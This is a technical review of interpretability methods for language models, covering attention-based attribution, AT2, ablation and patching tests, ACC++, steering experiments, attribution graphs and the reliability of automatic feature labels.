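*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared attention with gradients on seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. It kept the 20% of words that each method ranked highest, checked how much of the original prediction remained, and then did the same with 50 random sets of words of the same size. A win rate of 90% means that the method's words beat 90% of the random sets. Chance would give 50%.

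The comparison with random words matters because removing most of a text damages any prediction. When the researchers deleted the remaining words, ranking words by attention did worse than choosing them at random in 4 of 28 combinations of model and English dataset, and ranking by gradients did worse in 14. When gradients did badly, they often ranked words such as "a" at the start of a sentence above words such as "gorgeous". Attention generally did better than gradients on short film-review sentences, and the two were close on long reviews.

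However, the result can depend on how the researcher removes the words. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test but replaced the remaining words with words from other texts instead of deleting them. For Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate fell from 86.4%, slightly better than gradients, to 42.6%, worse than random. The win rate for gradients stayed at about 83%. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, attention scored about 77% both ways, so the evidence for attention is much better there.

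When Basu and Chakraborty changed the removal method, attention crossed their threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. A single score for the faithfulness of attention is therefore hard to defend, even for one model and one task. They also found no detectable correlation between win rates and overlap with the words that people had marked as reasons. Some attribution methods also spread their scores over more words than others. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by adjusting the scores so that each method keeps the same expected amount of information. It still finds that some methods pick out a compact set of words that is enough for the output, while others cover the evidence more broadly.

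Similar attention is also a poor predictor of whether models work alike. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, average attention was very similar across models, with squared correlations of 0.75 to 0.98, but the models differed much more in how they responded when parts of the input were removed. This weakens the case for inspecting an open model to understand a closed one, because a matching attention map would be weak evidence that the two rely on the same words.

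A single head's attention can also be misleading in translation models. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) examined four models on 50 linguistic phenomena, such as cases where the right translation depends on an earlier sentence. A head's average attention to the relevant words was not necessarily related to how well the model translated. They suggest that several heads had learned overlapping functions.

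### Learning which heads to trust

When most heads do not track the relevant words, averaging over all heads obscures the ones that do. *RCStat* (2025) gives an example from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, where head 30 attended precisely to the number that the answer required and head 16 attended mostly to irrelevant tokens. The average over the layer's heads highlighted the right number but also several unrelated tokens.

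Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed a method called AT2 that learns how much to rely on each head. It is meant for questions such as which sentences of a supplied document influenced an answer. For each sentence in the document, AT2 calculates:

*score = sum over all heads of (the head's coefficient × its attention to the sentence)*

A head's attention to a sentence is the sum over the sentence's tokens, averaged over the answer's tokens. In a made-up case with two heads, head 1 has a coefficient of 2.0 and gives 0.30 of its attention to sentence A and 0.05 to sentence B. Head 2 has a coefficient of 0.1 and gives 0.10 to A and 0.80 to B. Average attention ranks B higher, at 0.425 to A's 0.20. AT2 ranks A higher, with a score of 2.0 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.61 for A and 2.0 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.18 for B.

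Cohen-Wang and colleagues derived the coefficients from experiments on the model. They ran it on 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, each time hiding a random half or so of the tokens by preventing every head from attending to them. They recorded how probable the original answer remained, then adjusted the coefficients until the scores of the visible tokens predicted those probabilities as well as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model. After that, AT2 can attribute a new answer without hiding any more tokens.

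AT2 was tested on news summaries and three question-answering datasets, with Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. One measure was how far the answer's log-probability fell when the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences were hidden. The other compared the predicted and actual effects of hiding random sets of tokens or sentences. AT2 did consistently better than gradients and average attention on both measures. It roughly matched fitting a separate model to each answer, which needs at least 32 extra runs per answer.

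The gap between AT2 and average attention was largest for Phi-3.5-mini, on which average attention did badly. In one example, the model had to find a footballer's shortest field goal, and it mentioned kicks of 27, 21 and 25 yards. AT2 highlighted tokens related to those kicks, while average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when trained on a general collection of instructions as when trained on the task itself, so developers would not need a new set for every use.

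Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied AT2 to the intermediate reasoning that a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers, and got similar results. In another test, they used AT2's scores to drop less important passages before asking the model the same question again. This improved its answers on a dataset that mixes relevant passages with distracting ones, which suggests that the scores are useful in practice as well as on a benchmark.

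AT2 is fast enough that a user could click on a sentence in an answer and see the relevant parts of the document almost at once. It takes less than half as long as one ordinary run of the model, even when it has to recalculate the attention weights, which many efficient implementations don't store.

These results show that attention can reliably indicate what influences a model if it is first calibrated against the effects of removing words. They don't show that uncalibrated attention maps are reliable. The comparison also favours AT2 somewhat, because the researchers trained it to predict the effects of removal and then graded every method by those effects. Basu and Chakraborty's experiments show that a different way of removing words might change the ranking.

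Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two other weaknesses. AT2 adds up the effects of separate tokens, so it could misjudge pairs such as "Eiffel" and "Tower". Attention also relates to all the likely next tokens. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to words that support both, and the highlights for "cat" will include some of the evidence for "dog".

A high score means that a sentence influenced the answer, but the sentence may not support it. A model can misread a sentence and write something false as a result, so users who treat the highlights as citations still have to read the passage.

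Users can easily misread the coefficients in a layered display. A head may get a high coefficient because its attention follows the words that matter, even if other heads carry the content of those words to the output. A user who clicks from a highlighted sentence to the head with the largest coefficient would then find a good indicator of the answer's sources, but not necessarily a cause of the answer. Finding out whether the head affects the answer requires switching it off.

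## Tests that switch off or alter heads and features

Switching a component off tests the attribution it was given. If an interface credits head 7 of layer 21 with 2.1 of the 9 points in the score for "Paris", running the model again without that head should lower the score to about 6.9. A drop of about 2 would support the attribution. A drop of 6 would suggest that other components depended on the head, since direct logit attribution doesn't measure such indirect effects. A drop of 0.3 is harder to interpret, because either the attribution is wrong or other heads compensated for the missing one.

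Barez and colleagues define the measured effect of a component as a difference between two runs:

*effect = score in the ordinary run − score in the run with the component's output replaced*

The score is often the difference between two logits, such as "Paris" minus "Rome", so anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. The researcher must also choose what replaces the component, and this choice can completely change the result.

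### Ways to replace a component's output

In each test, the researcher first runs the model normally and records the score. The researcher then runs it again, overwriting the output of one head or feature partway through, and the later layers compute their outputs from the altered state.

| Method | What goes in | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | The model needed some output from the component |
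| Mean ablation | The component's average output over many texts | The model needed more here than the component's usual output |
| Resample ablation | Its output on randomly chosen other texts | The model needed output that suits this prompt |
| Activation patching | Its output on one carefully chosen second prompt | The component carries part of the difference between the two prompts |
| Feature steering | A feature's activity, scaled up, down or below zero | The feature can influence the output |

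Suppose a head adds 4.3 to the logit of "Paris" on the Eiffel Tower prompt, 4.0 on an average text and 1.0 on a text about football. Ignoring knock-on effects, zero ablation lowers the logit by 4.3, mean ablation by 0.3, and resampling from the football text by 3.3. (Averaged over many random texts, resampling would also give 0.3 if effects simply added up, but in a model with softmax and feed-forward layers they often don't.)

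Zero ablation is the easiest of these tests to misread. A head that writes the same output on every prompt looks vital when zeroed, even if it has nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower. Zeros may also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and mistakes made in that state reveal little about how it usually works. Resampling uses output that the head does produce, although that output may clash with the rest of the prompt.

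All three ablations test whether a component is necessary. If removing a group of heads reduces the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" from 4 points to 1, the group was necessary for 75% of that lead. To test whether the group is sufficient, the researcher keeps it unchanged and replaces everything else. A group may pass only one of these tests. If two heads each contribute enough to produce "Paris", either is sufficient, so neither is necessary. A head that only provides the information that the answer is a city may be necessary, but it can't produce "Paris" by itself.

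Removing any six heads from a small model does some damage, so Barez and colleagues recommend also removing random groups of the same size and comparing the effects. They write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

Steering supports a weaker conclusion than the other tests. If multiplying a feature by ten changes the answer, the model responds to the feature at that strength, but the feature may not have mattered at its original strength.

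### Patching Paris into a sentence about Rome

Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The landmarks may take different numbers of tokens, so their positions don't necessarily line up, but both prompts end with "in", where a researcher can swap a head's output. This is the kind of experiment that PatchLens makes available to students. With made-up scores, it goes as follows:

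1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save what head 7 of layer 21 writes at "in". "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 points.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt. "Rome" leads by 4 points, so the gap is −4.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the head's output at "in" with the saved one. "Paris" now leads by 1 point.

The patch moved the gap by 5 of the 8 points separating the two ordinary runs, a recovery of 62.5%, and the model now places the Colosseum in Paris.

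Even so, the result shows only that the head's output was enough to change the answer on this prompt, with everything else as the model computed it for the Colosseum. The head may not have been necessary on the Eiffel Tower prompt. Patching its output from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt might reduce the lead of "Paris" only from 4 points to 3, because other heads still supply the same information.

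The patch also can't detect anything the two prompts have in common. Both call for a place name, so a head that prepares the model to output one writes much the same thing in both runs, and swapping its output has almost no effect. The patch doesn't show whether the head carried "Paris", "France" or something specific to this tower, either. Prompts about the Louvre and a landmark in Lyon would help distinguish these possibilities.

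Recovery percentages also need careful interpretation. Replacing the whole final state at "in" recovers 100% in any model, because the model calculates the logits from that state alone. Barez and colleagues also point out that the percentage can go above 100 or below 0 and becomes unstable when the two ordinary runs have similar scores.

### One head, different reasons to attend

A patch can correctly identify a head that matters and still leave its user with the wrong idea of why. The best evidence for this comes from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, who developed a method called ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication). It needs only one run and no second prompt:

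1. Choose a head and a pair of positions, such as "in" attending to "Tower".
2. Split the state at one of the two positions into what each earlier component wrote, then split each of these parts along the directions that the head's QK part responds to.
3. Rank the resulting pieces, called signals, by how much they raised the attention weight, taking into account the competition from other positions.
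4. Remove the signals in that order until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

The removed signals explain why the head attended there, and the procedure repeats for the heads that helped write those signals. The threshold is 1.5 to 2.5 times the weight each position would get if attention were spread evenly. With 20 positions, the upper setting gives a threshold of 0.125.

ACC++ found that GPT-2 small handles the indirect object task differently depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads label "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", which causes head 9 of layer 9 to attend to "Kelly". When the answer is the first name, this can't work, so the same head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more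 with surface wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then".

Step 4 does the removal while recalculating one head's attention, so it establishes a cause of that attention but not of the model's answer. Franco and colleagues therefore tested the effect on the model's output separately. Removing the signals changed performance on the indirect object task more than removing random signals did, even though it barely altered the states (their cosine similarity before and after was close to 0.99). This is good evidence that some of the signals matter for the answer, but it doesn't confirm every arrow in a particular graph.

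ACC++ produces graphs small enough to inspect. For Gemma-2 2B on the indirect object task, they had 87 nodes and 215 connections on average, compared with 688 and 7,086 for its predecessor. The labels for the signals are less reliable. A language model wrote each label, and another judged whether it fitted the texts where the signal was strongest better than random texts. Only 63% of the labels passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also can't trace what made a feed-forward layer write a signal, which is a serious gap for questions about facts.

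### Steering tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues used steering in Claude 3.5 Haiku to test their explanations of why heads attend where they do. Their "Aunt Sally" test was unusually precise because they turned down the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" only in the keys of the heads that contributed most to the arrows from "Sally" to the final "Aunt", roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. The OV parts still received the unaltered state, so the heads could have copied "Sally" as before if they had attended to it. After the change, the model named other typical aunts instead of Sally.

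The name was still there to copy, so the result supports the claim that these features guide attention. Deleting the features everywhere would have been much less informative, since the model might have lost the name itself.

The model completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with *grand* ("big"). When the researchers turned down the "opposite" features in the queries of the relevant heads, *grand* became much less likely, and the model began to predict near-synonyms of *petit* such as *peu* and *faible*, or *petit* itself. This is what one would expect if the "opposite" features normally cause these heads to turn "small" into "large". Turning down "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

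For the question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features in the keys at option B, 1945. In two other versions, they also added these features to option A or option C. They regard the results as confirming that the features guide the choice of letter. The intervention was less precise than the one on "Sally" because it covered every token from the text of one option up to the text of the next, including the next option's letter.

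They also tested the banana question, trying to make the model treat a yellow banana as a red one. They strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the queries of two sets of heads, which seem to respond to matching and mismatching descriptions. Attention to "banana" fell in the matching heads and rose in the mismatching heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse the answer, but changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger scaling than changing "Yes" to "No". The researchers suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that one clear mismatch is enough for a "No".

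In their tests of attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activity because setting them to zero changed too little. On the acronym prompt, reversing the one feature for "say a word with A in second place" had only a minor effect on "DAG", while pushing it to −5 times its original activity had a clear effect. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Successful steering therefore shows that a feature pushes the answer in the expected direction, but it is poor evidence that the number on the screen is the right size.

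Some graphs nevertheless lead to predictions that would be hard to get right by luck. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the path for the last digit and left the size mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But when the features for the final 9 were suppressed, the model answered 91, and adding 6 to 6 would have given 92.

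### When other heads take over

Ablation can understate what a head contributed, because later parts of the model can compensate for its loss. Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the logit of "Mary" and head B, in a later layer, adds 0.2. When a researcher disables A, B attends to "Mary" more strongly and adds 1.7. The net effect of removing A is a drop of only 0.5, although A contributed 2.0 in the ordinary run. An interface that shows only one of these numbers should state which it is.

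When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, which copy the right name to the output, backup heads began to do more of the same work. A user who tested the name movers only by disabling them would wrongly conclude that they hardly matter.

Kamath and colleagues think the same kind of compensation explains why they had to steer so many heads on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. If one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start. To test this, they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, so that the patterns couldn't change in response. They then had to steer fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect. They call the explanation a hypothesis and haven't explored it in detail, but the result is hard to explain without some compensation through attention.

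Freezing the other heads gives a better estimate of what the steered heads did in the original run, but it predicts less well how the model would behave without the steered heads, because heads that aren't frozen can change their outputs in response.

### From a circuit to a sentence

Compensation also makes it harder to check explanations written in words. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) turned circuit results for GPT-2 small into sentences and tested whether the heads behind them caused the answer. The study used 50 prompts from the indirect object task.

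Mahale first patched each head between two versions of a prompt, the original and one with the names swapped. The right name led by 3.36 points on average in the original and trailed by 3.53 in the swapped version. Patching head 9 of layer 9 recovered 17.4% of the difference between the two versions, or about 1.2 points. The individual effects of the top six heads, including two of the known backup heads, add up to 61.4%.

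A template or a language model then put the results into words. In one case, the language model wrote that GPT-2 predicts "Mary" because head 9 of layer 9 gives "Mary" 66.5% of its attention and "John" 7.0%.

Mahale scored the cited heads in two ways. Sufficiency is the sum of their calculated contributions as a share of the right name's lead. Comprehensiveness is the share of the lead that disappears when the researcher ablates them. F1 combines the two:

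| Six heads chosen by | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching (the circuit) | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Attention pattern | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| Chance | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

Mahale concludes that the six circuit heads are sufficient but not necessary, because backup mechanisms compensate when they are removed. The low comprehensiveness fits that account, but the circuit's F1 is almost the same as that of six random heads, and ablating the random heads did slightly more damage. These scores provide hardly any evidence that the sentences cite the right heads. The patching itself and the match with Wang and colleagues' circuit are better evidence.

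The sufficiency score is also weaker than its name implies, because it only sums contributions. Testing whether these six heads could do the task alone would have required replacing all the other heads. The score was exactly 100% on every prompt, which suggests that the calculation capped it.

The sentences from the language model scored 99% for quality, compared with 60% for the templates. However, this score only measures whether a sentence names specific heads, gives attention percentages and mentions the prediction and both names, so a sentence could meet every criterion and still give a false reason. The example above presents an attention weight as the cause of the answer, but the ablation test checks the cited heads, not this causal claim.

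On 34% of the prompts, ablating the cited heads removed less than 15% of the lead. The model's confidence did not help identify these cases, because its correlation with comprehensiveness was only 0.009. Mahale recommends showing the comprehensiveness score next to each explanation, which would be useful if the interface also showed the score for random heads.

### How well attributions predict measured effects

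Testing a few heads or features on a chosen prompt can confirm an explanation of that prompt, but it doesn't show how reliable the display is in general. To check general reliability, researchers compare many calculated attributions with measured effects. They mostly report correlations, which can hide large errors in size. If the predicted effects are 1, 2 and 3 and the measured effects are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is ten times too large. Barez and colleagues suggest also reporting the average error when attributions are meant to estimate effects.

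Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how the features downstream changed. The average rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence and no effect, or the reverse. The influence scores also predicted changes in the final output better than direct arrows alone, and much better than how active a feature was. This is fairly good evidence that the graph helps users find features that matter, though the comparison ignored whether each effect was positive or negative.

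Part of the agreement comes from the design of the test. Because the researchers froze attention, a direct arrow is a fixed calculation from what one feature writes to what the next one reads. Adding or removing what the first feature writes therefore almost has to change the second by the expected amount. Ameisen and colleagues say such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed". If the graph has feature A raising B, B raising C, and C raising "Paris", then suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, so the real test is whether C and "Paris" also fall.

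A cross-layer feature writes to many layers. Adding its output to each of them during a run could count the same effect twice, because a change in layer 2 may already cause part of the change in layer 3. The researchers therefore calculated the altered feed-forward outputs in advance and held them fixed over a chosen range of layers, so that only the layers after that range could change in response.

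UNPACK's scores for connections tracked the damage from cutting them, but Chen and colleagues measured that damage by how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. The scores are therefore less relevant to a user who clicks "Paris" to find out about that one word.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tested graphs of 300 whole conversations. It compared the 40 strongest arrows between layers in each graph with the effects of altering each arrow's source feature. The predicted direction of the effect was right almost 100% of the time overall, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. The strongest arrows are probably the easiest to get right, so the result doesn't extend to the many weak ones that a user may also see.

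*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) warns that gradient-based methods systematically underestimate the effect of an ablation when a head's softmax is saturated, with nearly all its attention on one position. Suppose a head's attention scores for two positions are 10 and 0. The first position gets 99.995% of the attention, and small changes to its score barely alter that share. If one feature supplies 12 points of the first score, the gradient, which measures only the effect of small changes, gives an estimated drop in attention weight of about 0.0005 when the feature is removed. Removing it actually lowers the score to −2 and the weight to about 0.12. An interface that relied on the gradient would therefore show almost no effect for a feature that determines which position gets most of the attention.

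### Testing the original model, not its replacement

An attribution graph describes a replacement model rather than the original, so researchers can test a feature in either one. A test in the replacement model mostly checks the arithmetic, because the arrows into a feature add up to its input by construction. Changing one of them has the calculated effect whether or not the original model works that way. A test in the original model may not produce the predicted effect.

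The test using a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas meets this stricter standard. Researchers suppressed the "Texas" feature and substituted a "California" feature, and the original model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld argue that this test is partly independent of the replacement model, because a replacement model that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't occur.

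*DifFRACT* (2026) makes the same distinction for an image generator. It first checks that the graph is consistent with the replacement model, then ablates features in the original model, because a consistent graph might still predict the original's behaviour wrongly. It reports agreement comparable to that of the language-model graphs.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how far the replacement model drifts from the original by making the same change to the states of both and comparing the results in later layers. One layer on, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (roughly 37 degrees apart) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences then grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the changes became inaccurate much faster than their directions. A test that measures effects many layers downstream in the replacement can therefore give a clear result that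 doesn't hold in the original.

Imitating each layer well does not guarantee that the combined replacements will match the model's predictions. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, transcoders reproduced the outputs of single layers about as well as some substitutes built from the model's own neurons. But when they replaced all the layers together, the transcoder version's predictions were substantially further from the original model's than those of the neuron-based version.

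*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how a replacement model can reach the right answers through the wrong steps. In a toy model with a known mechanism, cross-layer transcoders turned multi-step computations into sums of one-step computations. If the original model worked out "Texas" from "Dallas" and then "Austin" from "Texas", but the transcoder had a feature that went directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", the graph would show no intermediate step. Suppressing the original's "Texas" state would then change the answer, but a reader could not predict this from the graph. Experiments inside the replacement could not reveal the mistake, because the replacement has no "Texas" step.

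Graphs made with cross-layer transcoders therefore need more testing in the original model. The toy result is also a reason to build a second graph with a separate transcoder for each layer. If only the second graph has a "Texas" step, the researcher knows to test whether the original model uses that step.

Tests in the original model still depend partly on the replacement model. Researchers can suppress or add only the directions that the transcoder learned as features, so they can't test a concept that has no feature. Ameisen and colleagues also froze the original model's attention patterns in most of their experiments on attribution graphs, so those experiments miss any effect that works by changing where a head looks. Kamath and colleagues tested for some of these effects with the aunt and banana prompts, where they set out to measure the change in attention.

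## What heads and features do across many texts

Switching off a head on one prompt tests what the head did on that prompt. But interfaces also display names for heads and features, such as "answer-selection head" or "landmarks in Paris", and most readers will assume that a name holds for other texts too. To check this, researchers have to examine the component on a large sample of ordinary text, where it may usually do something else.

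### How HeadVis works

Anthropic built HeadVis for this kind of check. A user starts with a scatter plot in which every point is an attention head, and chooses what the axes and colours measure. One option is the induction score. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, the score is the head's average attention from the second A to B. Heads with an extreme score on some measure often do something interpretable.

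Selecting a head opens passages from a large dataset, grouped by the strongest attention weight in each. Hovering over a token shows which tokens the head attends to from that position. For any pair of tokens, the user can request a QK attribution, which lists the pairs of features that contribute to the attention score, and an OV attribution, which lists the features the head copied and those it wrote.

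Another view plots the head's queries, keys and outputs using principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions in which the numbers vary most. Separate clusters suggest that the head does different jobs, though Luger and colleagues use the plots to generate hypotheses, not to test them. Anthropic's internal version can also run a head on sentences the user types and rank all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. The open-source code has neither function, though the researchers needed both for the hardest of their four case studies. All four concern heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

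### A head that matches rhymes

An ordinary induction head matches the current token to an earlier occurrence of it. Luger and colleagues found one that matches sounds instead. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. The strongest pair in the QK attribution joins a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV part works as in any induction head, copying the line break and making the model more likely to end the line after "gleam".

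This head was the easiest of the four to explain because a few features account for both parts. But a user who searched only by induction score could miss it, since the score counts only exact repeats. Similar heads match words across languages, words with their opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

### One head with three jobs

Earlier research had identified an early-layer head that computes the width of the current line, with help from heads that count characters. Luger and colleagues found that this head also does two unrelated things on ordinary text. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. The head also attends from later pieces of long words to earlier ones, such as from "ability" back to "interpret". The three jobs form separate clusters in the plots of queries,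 keys and outputs, and the researchers saw few passages that fit none of them.

A list of what a head does can be correct and still omit the range of inputs on which the head does it. For a single year, the QK attribution pairs a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this cut-off, and a user who checked 1776 and 1945 would have had no reason to suspect it.

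A head can do several jobs because its output is a long list of numbers. It can write the result of each job in a different direction, which lets later parts of the model separate the results. A neuron writes in only one direction, so separating its meanings requires other neurons. Because a head can do several jobs, an interface that gives each head a single fixed name will sometimes be wrong. For example, the name "line-width head" doesn't help a user who clicks "776".

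### A head named after a rare job

Steering tests on the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War supported the idea that some heads attend to the correct option. Luger and colleagues examined one of these, the answer-selection head, on ordinary text. None of the passages where it attended most strongly was a multiple-choice question.

The head was also active in a dialogue between two speakers and on a sentiment classification task. In each case, its OV part copied content from the attended token. Its QK part matched content the model had marked as relevant with a position where it was about to produce such content. Choosing an answer is one example of this, but far from the most common.

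It is hard to say whether the head does one job or many. Its queries, keys and outputs vary continuously without forming clusters, and completely different features are active in each kind of text. The researchers therefore checked which features are most similar to the "correct answer" feature after the head turns them into keys. The closest ones also mark relevant content of some kind, even though their directions are nearly unrelated in the residual stream. When the researchers repeated the check for the line-width head's year features, the closest features were all about years.

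Their best guess is that the answer-selection head does one general job, but they "aren't fully convinced". They looked at only a handful of examples, and the description "content marked as relevant" is so vague that almost any passage could be made to fit it. A description can be tested on thousands of passages only if it is precise enough that some of them could contradict it.

### The odd city out

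The fourth head mostly attends between places, people and teams, but at first it wasn't clear why. In a passage about basketball, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. Luger and colleagues then wrote their own sentences, in which the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, who did play for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in the list.

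To test this pattern, they generated 185 sentences that each name five cities and state that all are in one country, although one is abroad. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The head's queries and keys fit this result. A country's query points away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and is nearly unrelated to the keys of other cities (0.01). In the residual stream, a country and its cities are slightly similar (0.17), so the head reverses the relationship.

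The pattern is much less clear on ordinary text. Some of the head's passages have nothing to do with places, and others show attention between places in the same region with no odd one out. The researchers think they have found part of what the head does with places. The 98% measures how reliably the head follows the rule in sentences written to fit it, not how much of the head's other activity the rule explains.

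### When the attended token is not what matters

In one passage from this case study, about a trip to Zambia, the head's attention seemed to make no sense. From "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head put 0.87 of its attention on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

In the QK attribution, the strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". The word "a" has no connection with Zambia, so Luger and colleagues looked for a head that could have put the feature there. They found an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian non-profit. This head writes Zambian features at the position of "a", and the later head responded to those features rather than to the word itself.

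Swapping the country gave further support for the rule. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10, and with the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. So attention to "a" is generally higher with a country that doesn't match the Zambian features than with Zambia, but it was unusually high with Ivory Coast, and the rule doesn't explain why.

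A display with only words and lines would connect "Ivory" to "a". Most users would dismiss this link as noise or invent a grammatical reason for it. To prevent these mistakes, an interface has to show which features were active at the attended position and, ideally, which earlier head wrote them.

### How features get their labels

These explanations depend on feature labels such as "Zambian", so their accuracy matters as much as that of the attention scores. Most labels come from an automatic procedure:

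1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record where the feature is active.
2. Select some passages, usually those where it is most active, and mark the relevant tokens.
3. Ask a language model to describe what the marked tokens have in common.
4. Give the description to a second language model, which predicts where the feature will be active in new passages, and compare its predictions with the real activity.

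The details vary a lot. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bases each description on up to ten passages where the feature is most active, plus five from each quarter of its activity range so that weak activity counts too. For scoring, it mixes passages where the feature is active with random passages where it isn't, and with harder ones where it is inactive but a similar feature is active. If a feature responds only to French cities, the label "cities" might pass the test with random passages but fail when the inactive passages mention Rome and Madrid.

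The second model can predict a yes-or-no answer or a number for each token. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used numbers to score existing Neuronpedia labels for 1,550 features of Llama 3.1 8B. The average correlation between predicted and real activity was only 0.43. Some of the shortfall may come from the predicting model, but they also found errors in the labels. A Neuronpedia label is therefore a reasonable first guess about a feature, but a poor substitute for reading the feature's passages.

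### Errors to expect in a label

Many labels are too broad to identify a single feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 hand-labelled features and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. On average, knowing the label narrows the choice only to the equivalent of about seven equally likely features. Automatic labels are probably no more specific, since the people who wrote the manual ones had seen each feature's full pattern of activity. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tries to filter out broad labels by instructing its grading model to treat phrases like "important words" with caution and not to reward descriptions of a sentence's general topic.

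A label can also be too narrow. If the ten strongest passages all mention Paris, a feature for French cities may get the label "Paris". The risk is greatest when the text collection lacks variety, because the label can describe only what was in the collection.

Labels can also mislead when a feature is weakly active, because a feature often has a clear meaning when it is strongly active but a mixture of meanings when it isn't. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for a question about Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds to Jordan's name but more strongly to the word "synergy". A label based on the passages that activate the feature most would put "synergy" in an explanation about basketball. The researchers sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

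Some features also depend on what is missing from a text. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in GPT-2 small that is active at the end of web addresses unless "twitter" has appeared, because "twitter" draws attention away from the rest of the address and suppresses the feature. Someone who read only the passages where the feature is active would see web addresses in all of them and could not detect the exception. Friedman and colleagues found such exceptions for over a quarter of the features they examined in the first layer. They also added words that should suppress a feature to passages where it was active, and its activity fell further with each extra copy. Other features depend on counts, such as one that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

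One proposal is to replace labels with lists of rules, such as "active at 'then' if 'If' came earlier". About 100 rules per feature describe most of the features well. Rules are easier to test than a phrase like "conditional sentences", but a list of 100 is too long to show a user who has clicked on a word. Features in later layers also need more rules, and the rules describe them less well.

Words outside the excerpt on the screen may also activate a feature. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, traced what activates individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. An interface that shows a few words around each marked token will often leave out the word that activated the feature.

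Even an accurate label may not describe what a feature does on a particular prompt. In the graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the legal part is irrelevant to the answer, "Austin", but could matter on another prompt.

### How often experts can explain an output

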